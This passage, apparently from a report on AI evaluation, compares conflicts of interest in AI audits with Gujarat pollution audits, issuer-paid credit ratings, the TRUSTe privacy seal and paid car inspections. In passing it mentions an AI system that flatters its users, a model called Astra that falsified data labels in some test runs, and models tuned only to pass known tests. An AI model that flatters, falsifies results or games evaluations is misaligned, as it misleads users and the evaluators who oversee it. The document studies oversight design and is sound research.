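Warnings about AI systems themselves also seem to change opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three warnings with 2,610 people, using an AI system that tended to flatter its users. The two more specific warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

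### The expectation gap

Brundage and colleagues fear that AI audits will have an expectation gap, a problem already familiar from financial audits. A financial auditor tests samples of a company's records, then gives an opinion on whether its accounts are free of errors large enough to mislead a reader. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty, and does not promise that the company will survive. If the company collapses a month later, investors may feel betrayed even though the auditor did everything the standards required.

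Part of the gap between what the public expects from audits and what auditors deliver comes from unrealistic expectations, which a clearer explanation might correct. The rest comes from weak standards or poor work, which only better audits can correct. Auditors who blame the whole gap on public ignorance therefore overlook the profession's share of it.

AI labels seem to produce a similar gap between what people expect a label to mean and what it covers. Scharowski and colleagues asked 12 interviewees whether the Swiss label's criteria meant what they had expected. Eleven implied that they did for "security", but only two for "fair user interaction". Some interviewees warned that the label could encourage "blind trust" because it did not report how accurate an AI system was. In the larger survey, 55% thought that the label addressed their concerns about AI, although its designers made it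 for digital services in general.

In the survey that Carmona Clavijo and colleagues analysed, 67% of the 982 respondents said it was important to them that the FDA had approved the AI tool for detecting eye disease. People who were more comfortable with the tool were more likely to say this, and the researchers suggest that they may treat approval as a proxy for safety and effectiveness. However, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled devices with FDA approval, which found that 24% had no clinical performance study and that only 2% of the existing studies were randomised trials.

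Approved devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled, so better public understanding of what approval means would not solve the whole problem. Still, the FDA may have had other evidence for these devices, and a low-risk tool may not need a trial.

### From survey answers to real decisions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public judging products in imaginary situations, where misplaced trust had no real consequences for them. Researchers also showed participants each label and often explained it, whereas a real customer may never notice it. Bracic and colleagues caution that preferences in online surveys may not match what people do. Experience with a product could also reverse a label's effect. OwnYourAI summarises another experiment in which unreliable performance damaged trust more when the AI system was certified, because people had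 expected more of it.

Regulators and corporate buyers may respond quite differently from the public. They can employ experts and ask to see the full evaluation, so an empty endorsement should impress them less. But a manager may value a certificate without believing it, because it provides an excuse if the product fails. Surveys of the public can't measure how often this happens.

The experiments also don't show whether labels raise trust in the right systems. To find out, researchers would need to give participants a mix of safe and unsafe systems, endorsed by both careful and careless certifiers, and see which ones they relied on. A fictional product like MyJob has no actual level of safety, so participants' trust in it can't be accurate or inaccurate.

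## Experiments on auditors paid by the firms they inspect

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines how honestly auditors report under "auditee pays", where the firm being inspected chooses and pays its auditor. Because a factory's pollution can be measured again, the researchers could check auditors' reports against a second team's readings. Their two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat also tested whether better terms would make auditors more truthful.

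### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant that might pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

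The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed fresh certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and low prices may explain why. Auditing a typical textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants paid 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

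### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new terms and left the other 240 under the old system.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant on the new terms, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invented ten readings would have had an 11% chance that none of them would be rechecked.

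In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### Reported and actual pollution

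Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% belonged in that range. They also made some very clean plants look dirtier than they were by reporting readings just below the limit, probably because inventing a number is cheaper than measuring one.

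Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new terms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Under the old system, about 56% of readings were within the limit, but auditors reported about 85% as compliant. If they passed every reading that deserved to pass, a report of compliance was true about 66% of the time, little better than the 56% chance that any given reading was within the limit. Under the new terms, a report of compliance was true about 92% of the time. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

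Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants on the new terms than at plants on the old ones, although the plants on the new terms were, if anything, slightly cleaner. So the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants on the new terms also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the cut at 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few extreme readings affect the size of the average reduction, which shrinks by nearly half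 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

The regulator's penalties explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

### Which change made the difference?

The researchers tested the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the trial does not show that changing who pays is enough. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on audits of AI systems, says audits in the trial became more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool instead of by the audited firm. But these auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee, could not choose which plants they audited, and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements.

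Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win clients with a reputation for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little could not afford to do the work. This fits Bolton and colleagues' conclusion that a rater with a guaranteed fee also needs supervision, but the trial did not test it directly.

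Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Taking the measurements properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, but the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who didn't fear rechecks would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

There is weaker evidence that two of the other parts, accuracy pay and rechecks, mattered. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants on the new terms rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no such rise under the old system. Auditors under the old system became more accurate after a recent recheck of one of their plants. This finding is tentative, but it suggests that checking an auditor's work can help even if the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

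### What became of the reform

In 2012 the regulator's leaders approved a plan to assign auditors randomly, set their fees in advance and have academic experts recheck their work. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the trial, the first two changes took effect in January 2015, after the court agreed, but the on-site rechecks had still not begun in 2019. Regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but did not adopt them.

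J-PAL reports that software now assigns Gujarat's auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can influence the choice, and that plants pay a fixed fee. It says the regulator has adopted the tested reforms, which seems generous if the regulator left out the rechecks that exposed false readings. Without rechecks, the regulator has no good way to tell whether auditors have stayed honest.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits government bodies, later examined audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on 26 industrial plants in Gujarat. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in the state, found that data in the audits differed from the regulator's own inspections and the plants' continuous monitors. The public could not see the audit reports, and most lacked figures for total emissions. The mismatches don't prove dishonesty, since emissions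 vary from day to day, but prompt rechecks could have helped identify the cause.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment and ban auditors with a financial interest in the project. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also let auditors accept assignments from the companies themselves, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) noted that the rules do not address conflicts of interest created by how auditors are paid.

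### Bias without dishonesty

Many auditors in Gujarat must have known that their readings were false. Other auditors may slant a judgement without noticing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States would favor the side they worked for. Each auditor read five accounting problems that the existing rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared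 with 21% for those working for the investor. The participants' own figures leaned in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The gap is modest, but a few words about an imaginary employer produced it. The participants also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. A real client, with fees and years of contact, might have more influence, but a real auditor also has to worry about lawsuits and criminal penalties. In a 1996 study by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, cited by Moore and colleagues, auditors who felt accountable to a client were also more likely to report favourably than those who felt accountable to colleagues.

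Having auditors work out their own figure before judging the company's, rather than after, made no significant difference. Asking evaluators to form their own view first may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, although this was only one small test.

Two further experiments used members of the public and students, and tested whether payment for accuracy could remove the bias. In the first, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After reading about a small company, the agents advised their clients on its price. They then gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors. The payment did not remove the bias. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought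 their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average valuation was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

Agents on a flat fee were not significantly less biased than those who earned more when their client got a better price, or those who hoped for more business. In the other experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the two sides still ended up $5 million apart. Moore and colleagues concluded that serving a client affected private judgement more than money did. However, each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The $3 reward was also small, and some agents may have repeated their earlier advice to be consistent.

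Payment for accuracy seems to have worked better in Gujarat, perhaps because auditors who invent readings already know how to get true ones, and a bonus can give them a reason to report those instead. A bonus can't easily correct a mistake that people don't know they are making, and many of the agents didn't know how far off their valuations were. In the last experiment, 57% of them bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were right.

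### How far the results carry over to AI

Some AI tests are fairly similar to pollution readings. A second team with the same model version and tools could repeat some of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges and compare the results. Random rechecks would discourage careless or invented findings, but they work less well for rare behaviour. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, so a second team that tried only 100 runs would have about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

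Many judgements about AI risk have no agreed true value. When Google's outside testers rated a model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", no measurement could show whether they were right. If a second team had rated it "high", readers would not have known which team was mistaken. The accounting problems had the same limitation. Moore and colleagues could show that an imaginary employer changed auditors' decisions, but not which group was closer to the truth. Without a correct answer, nobody can pay evaluators for accuracy either. Evaluators could agree in advance which test results would count as moderate or high, so that they make the hardest judgements before they know whom the results will favour.

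A recheck also can't reveal problems that the original audit didn't look for. Gujarat's rules specified which pollutants to measure and how to report them, but an AI developer may influence what an evaluator examines. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of Pymetrics, which sells hiring software and helped frame the questions for its own audit.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat, because few organisations can test the most advanced models. The Gujarat trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, many of which could do the same job. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would probably suit AI too. *Outsider Oversight* concludes from the trial that audited companies should ideally neither choose nor directly pay their auditors, an idea behind proposals for pooled funding.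 Brundage and colleagues do not rule out direct payment, but advise audit firms not to depend heavily on any one client.

The size of the improvement in Gujarat may not carry over either, because the old system was so corrupt. AI evaluators who publish their methods and value their reputations probably invent far fewer results, so a similar reform would have less to correct. The laboratory findings are more worrying for these evaluators because they concern people who are trying to be accurate. Even an evaluator whose pay never depends on the result may see the developer as the client. An evaluator who feels responsible to donors worried about AI could lean the other way and exaggerate a risk.

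Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the plants. Plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear, and they kept polluting much as before even though their auditors had become more honest. If AI testing is voluntary, a developer may also have little to fear from a bad report.

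## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond (a loan that investors can buy and sell). Investors who doubt a rating may wait years to learn whether it was too generous, whereas inspectors in Gujarat could measure a factory's smoke a second time. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. On S&P's scale, AAA is the best grade and D means the borrower has already failed to pay. Bonds rated BBB or better count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Senator Carl Levin, who chaired a Senate inquiry into the financial crisis, put the historical expected loss at under 0.05% for AAA investments and under 1% for BBB ones (Levin 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*).

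The issuer usually pays for a credit rating, and investors use it for free. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500, so a rating for a $500 million bond could cost up to $212,500.

### How issuers came to pay

Investors paid for the first ratings. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most of the railroad bonds listed in the United States. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield (the annual return buyers demanded) rose. No rule obliged anyone to heed the book, and public information largely explained its grades, so buyers apparently acted on them because they valued Moody's opinion.

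Selling ratings to investors works only if the buyers don't share them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, quote the economist Lawrence White's observation that the rating agencies' move to charging issuers coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Moody's made the change in 1970 and S&P in 1974.

By then some of the agencies' customers needed ratings for legal reasons. White (2010), in *Markets*, describes how financial regulators outsourced their judgements to the agencies by requiring financial institutions to use agency ratings. Banks and insurers must hold more capital, a cushion against losses, when the bonds they own have lower ratings, and some pension funds may not hold junk bonds at all. An issuer that obtains a BBB rating instead of BB can therefore sell to buyers whom the rules would otherwise deter or bar, even if BBB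 is the wrong grade.

For many of these purposes, only ratings from agencies recognised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, were accepted. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the SEC added only four agencies to the original three in 25 years and never published its criteria. By the end of 2000, mergers had cut the number back to the original three. In effect, the agencies' ratings gave bonds credibility that was partly borrowed from the SEC.

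These rules also make it hard to tell how much information a modern rating contains. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a rating that carried no information could still move a bond's price by changing who was allowed to buy the bond. The same problem would arise if a government required developers to get a recognised evaluator's approval before releasing AI models. Developers would seek the approval, and customers might prefer approved models, even if the evaluator's tests were useless.

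### What happened when S&P changed its payer

Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and the two often rated the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's rated the same bond higher on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain why S&P caught up.

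The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It cut the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which was worth $51,000 a year in 1974 on a typical bond in the sample. In the published version of the study, Jiang and colleagues report that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds on which it had a greater conflict of interest, meaning those that would bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality.

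S&P's higher ratings may have been accurate. Becker and Milbourn note that raters consider a company's private information only if the company pays, so some of the increase could reflect good news that issuers had not shared before. To explain the whole pattern, though, that news would have had to come mainly from issuers that paid the most or had the greatest need for a better rating. Jiang and colleagues' explanation, that issuers gained bargaining power when they became the customers, seems more likely.

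Generous ratings can also bring an agency more business. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* found that Moody's and Fitch both gained market share and collected larger fees after they recalibrated some of their ratings upwards.

### Two kinds of competitor

Legislators have often hoped that more competition would make rating agencies more careful. Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to test this. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport.

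Where Fitch gained more market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, junk-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years in industries where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share.

Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because S&P and Moody's rate essentially all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. A company can buy an extra rating from Fitch but can't suppress a bad one from S&P. Becker and Milbourn argue that competition reduced the future profits a good reputation could earn, so the older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this is a lower *R*, which means a smaller fee is enough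 to make lying worthwhile.

Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so some other feature of those industries might explain both its growth and the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch expanded mainly in industries that were borrowing more, or where default was harder to predict from company accounts. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) thought the problem serious enough to re-examine the data with further controls in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Competition does not always lower quality. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies' ratings in which the content of ratings improved when S&P entered a market that had had only one rater.

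The effect of a new competitor may depend on who pays it. Egan-Jones, a small agency, charges investors. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of 588 companies before and after Egan-Jones began covering them, using about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011. It judged S&P's accuracy by how closely the ratings followed each company's estimated probability of default. After Egan-Jones began its coverage, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to credit risk, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades.

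S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. This suggests that a lower published rating made S&P's generous ratings more embarrassing, and that S&P was not simply copying its rival. Egan-Jones may have chosen to cover companies just as they were becoming riskier or more newsworthy, which could also have made S&P more attentive. Xia ran three further tests to show that the coverage itself mattered, but the evidence is still weaker than evidence from a random assignment like Gujarat's.

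Company managers also seem to have reacted, since they gain less by hiding a problem that someone else is likely to publish. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones started rating their firms, and that the effect was stronger where issuer-paid raters tended to inflate ratings.

### AAA ratings on mortgage securities

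The worst failures involved products much more complex than company bonds. In the years before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into mortgage-backed securities, and often bundled those securities again into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). They divided each bundle into slices called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first, so they lose nothing until losses have wiped out everyone below them.

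A rater can be lenient without changing any letter grade, by letting the bank make the AAA tranche larger. Suppose a CDO holds $100 million of loans and its AAA tranche is worth $70 million. The loans can lose $30 million before AAA investors lose anything. If the bank persuades the rater to accept an AAA tranche of $80 million, the bank has more AAA securities to sell, but the loans can lose only $20 million before AAA investors start losing money.

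Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined this kind of leniency in 916 CDOs. They compared the size of the AAA tranches that a leading agency approved with the size its own model supported. Their working paper, Griffin and Tang (2009), gives more detail. 84% of the agency's adjustments favoured the issuer, and on average the approved AAA tranche exceeded the model's figure by 12.1% of the CDO. In the fifth of CDOs where the model supported the least AAA debt, its figure was 42.6% of the CDO, but the agency approved 69.4%. In the fifth where the model supported the most, the agency made almost no adjustment.

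Departing from a model is not in itself misconduct, because a good analyst may know things the model leaves out. But Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the CDO manager's experience or by extra protections such as insurance. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, the opposite of what one would expect if the analysts had spotted hidden strengths. In addition, 91.2% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's own standard for AA, the next grade down. After accounting for both the adjustments and this lower standard, the average AAA tranche had only the protection appropriate to BBB.

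*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the assumptions two departments of one agency made about the same kinds of CDO. The ratings department, which graded new deals, was more optimistic than the surveillance department, which monitored them afterwards and had different financial incentives. CDOs rated on more optimistic assumptions were more likely to be downgraded. So the agency had more accurate information but did not use it when rating new deals.

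The evidence is mixed on whether banks shopped for the most lenient rater or raters adjusted their standards to match one another. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that tranches with only one rater were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests shopping. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. The two agencies often disagreed widely about the risks in a CDO but still approved AAA tranches of the same size. An investor who saw two AAA ratings might reasonably have taken them for independent opinions, when one agency may have stretched its standards to match the other.

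The Senate inquiry found that by 2010 the agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA securities issued in 2006 that were backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), and 91% of those issued in 2007. The three agencies' combined annual revenue had doubled from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products. In one email, an S&P analyst complained that a new model was late because staff had to "massage" its mortgage figures "to preserve market share".

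In an email, a Merrill Lynch banker agreed to Moody's fees for one deal on the understanding that the two firms would seek "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". The email looks less damning in a longer version, which reached the inquiry the day before its hearing and shows that Moody's told the bank its analysis was independent of the fees. Levin corrected the record at the hearing.

### How much was honest error?

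The agencies' main defence was that almost nobody foresaw the collapse in house prices. Their models also had little relevant data. Traditional 30-year mortgages had default rates of 1% to 2%, but by the mid-2000s lenders were selling new, riskier kinds of loan, and no one knew how many of those borrowers would default. An honest rater could have made disastrous forecasts from such data, and this probably explains much of the 93%.

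The agencies' later conduct is harder to explain as honest error. In July 2006 S&P adopted a stricter model for mortgage securities, which required 40% more protection for BBB-rated subprime securities, but chose not to apply it to securities it had already rated. Moody's made the same choice. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, concluded that the agencies' failures played an essential part in the crisis. It blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, and a shortage of staff despite record profits.

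Investors also lost less money than the downgrade figures suggest. A junk rating means a serious risk of some loss, and holders of downgraded AAA tranches were still first in line for payment. The National Bureau of Economic Research's research summary *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* reports that AAA mortgage securities issued from 2006 to 2008 had cumulative losses of about 2.3% by 2013. The researchers studied 8,615 deals and concluded that the ratings were probably not a major cause of the crisis.

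Even so, 2.3% is more than forty times the expected loss that Levin gave for AAA investments, and more than twice the figure for BBB. The comparison is rough because the two figures may cover different periods. It suggests that the AAA label badly understated the risk, even though most AAA investors got nearly all their money back.

Ratings can misstate how risky bonds are and still rank them in roughly the right order. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends the issuer-pays system, found that securities with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. A fund could use this ranking to choose between two mortgage securities, but a regulator who set a bank's capital according to the usual meaning of AAA could not rely on it.

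Ratings of company bonds had a better record. Becker and Milbourn cite strong evidence from Covitz and Harrison that from 1997 to 2002 the agencies' concern for their reputations outweighed their conflicts of interest. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that some investors also adjust for the conflict, demanding higher yields when an issuer-paid rating is more favourable than an investor-paid one.

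### Raters paid by investors

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that it was not clearly more accurate. This suggests that issuers' money is not the whole problem. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often, however. These findings don't contradict Xia's result, since a less accurate rater can still improve a rival's ratings by publishing an unwelcome opinion.

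Investors may also want generous ratings. A fund manager who must hold safe bonds but wants a high return will look for highly rated bonds with high yields. Fazeli found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which could help its customers avoid capital requirements. Insurers have the same motive, because a better rating lets them hold less capital against a bond. The temptation is probably strongest for debt sold privately, where few outsiders can see the rating or compare it with a market price.

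Who owns a rating agency can also affect its ratings. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated bonds from important companies in those shareholders' portfolios more favourably than S&P did. The gap widened with the size and length of the shareholders' investment. Changing who pays for ratings would not remove this kind of tie.

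Copying also remains a problem. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) gives free-riding by other investors as one reason investor-paid raters do not take over the market. China may provide a new test of the investor-pays model. Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025) reports that agencies there have begun piloting it after several top-rated companies defaulted. Short summaries will stay free, but the full analyses will probably be sold.

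### How close is the comparison with AI?

AI evaluation looks more like rating CDOs than rating company bonds, mainly because the client controls the data. Public companies publish detailed accounts, so S&P and Moody's can rate their bonds without permission. Becker and Milbourn explain that issuers of complex products could avoid a rating by withholding information. Outsiders can also test a released AI model without permission, but they need the developer's help to examine an unreleased one.

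An evaluator needs some independence to refuse to give an opinion when a client withholds information. In early 2007 the bank UBS asked S&P and Moody's to rate a CDO called Vertical. An S&P analyst complained to colleagues that the UBS banker would not cooperate and that such deals were "likely not to perform". Both agencies rated Vertical's top tranches AAA that April and downgraded them six months later.

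Banks also knew roughly what result to expect. They had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could redesign a CDO until it just qualified for the grade they wanted. If they and an agency still disagreed, they could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. AI developers can similarly run well-known tests on a model and adjust it until it passes, before inviting an evaluator to run them. This improves safety if the adjustments fix the underlying problem, but they may only teach the model to pass the tests. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some of their tests secret.

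Rating agencies and AI evaluators also both face time pressure. Bankers wanted complex deals closed within days, and sometimes pushed for the removal of analysts who resisted. Apollo had only a short time to test Astra, and it stated how little the results could support. A letter grade leaves a rater no room for that kind of caveat. AI evaluators also get most of their work from a few large clients, as the rating agencies did from the banks that assembled mortgage securities.

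Some AI evaluators take no fees from developers, so they avoid the most obvious source of bias in credit ratings. The findings about Moody's shareholders and Egan-Jones's customers suggest that it is still worth asking who funds these evaluators and what those funders hope to hear.

A harder problem is that AI has few repeated outcomes against which to score an evaluator. Researchers exposed the faults in credit ratings by following thousands of bonds until they were repaid or defaulted, and in the meantime they could compare the ratings with market prices. AI developers release only a few leading models each year, each different from the last, and the harms that matter most may never have happened before.

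## Certification marks and paid inspections

Certifications and inspections of websites, cars and factories can be checked against repeated outcomes, which AI safety lacks. Researchers have made these comparisons, and in several markets approval was very weak evidence of actual performance.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s as a non-profit, charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal showing that they met its privacy standards. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

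Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software visited about half a million popular websites, entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form, and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered on a separate virtual computer, scanned them for spyware, and looked for scams and other hazards.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less. The difference persisted when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

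Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the sellers who most want a certificate are the ones who least deserve it. A dubious site has much to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints about its members after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later accused of selling the personal details of 7.2 million users.

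TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It could also fairly say that SiteAdvisor wasn't testing for privacy, which was what TRUSTe's rules covered. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules. But many visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, much as people in the experiments on AI labels read more into a label than it covered.

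The seal also seems to have lost value. None of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, but 3.4% of those that held it in January 2006 were. Edelman had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour in the meantime. The early members were mostly reputable companies that wanted an alternative to government regulation. Later members could borrow credibility from them, because the same seal appeared on the websites of Microsoft and eBay.

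A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumer complaints, and to have a satisfactory record with it. It did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, though there were too few sites for the difference from uncertified ones to be statistically significant. Strictness may have made the seal more informative, but the business was not successful. It had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

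In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. The agency alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual checks on seal holders between 2006 and January 2013. It also said that TRUSTe, after becoming a for-profit company in 2008, had failed to make its clients stop describing it as a non-profit. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process. TRUSTe's chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The law firm Winston & Strawn noted that TRUSTe put the missed checks at under 10% of the total. Even if that is right, visitors had no way to tell which seals were out of date.

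### Drivers who want to pass

Many governments license private garages to test cars for excessive pollution. The driver chooses and pays the garage and usually wants a pass, while other people breathe most of the exhaust.

California's officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen vehicles a year at the roadside, giving researchers a benchmark for private garages. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, reports that private inspectors cut the share of vehicles that failed from about 40% to about 20%. But dealers' inspectors were no more lenient than the state's with newer cars whose emissions repairs were under warranty. Owners of these cars had less to lose from a failure.

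Hubbard found that garages had a stronger incentive to pass cars and keep their customers than to fail cars and earn money from the repairs. Drivers were 30% more likely to choose a garage where their car had previously passed than one where it had failed. In the long run, failing one more car a month would reduce a garage's monthly inspection profits by about $47.

The garage seems to affect test results as much as the inspector's character does. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, analysed more than three million tests and followed inspectors who worked at more than one station. The inspectors' pass rates moved almost immediately towards those of their colleagues at each station, although some personal differences remained. Hiring honest people is therefore only a partial safeguard if their employer depends on lenient results.

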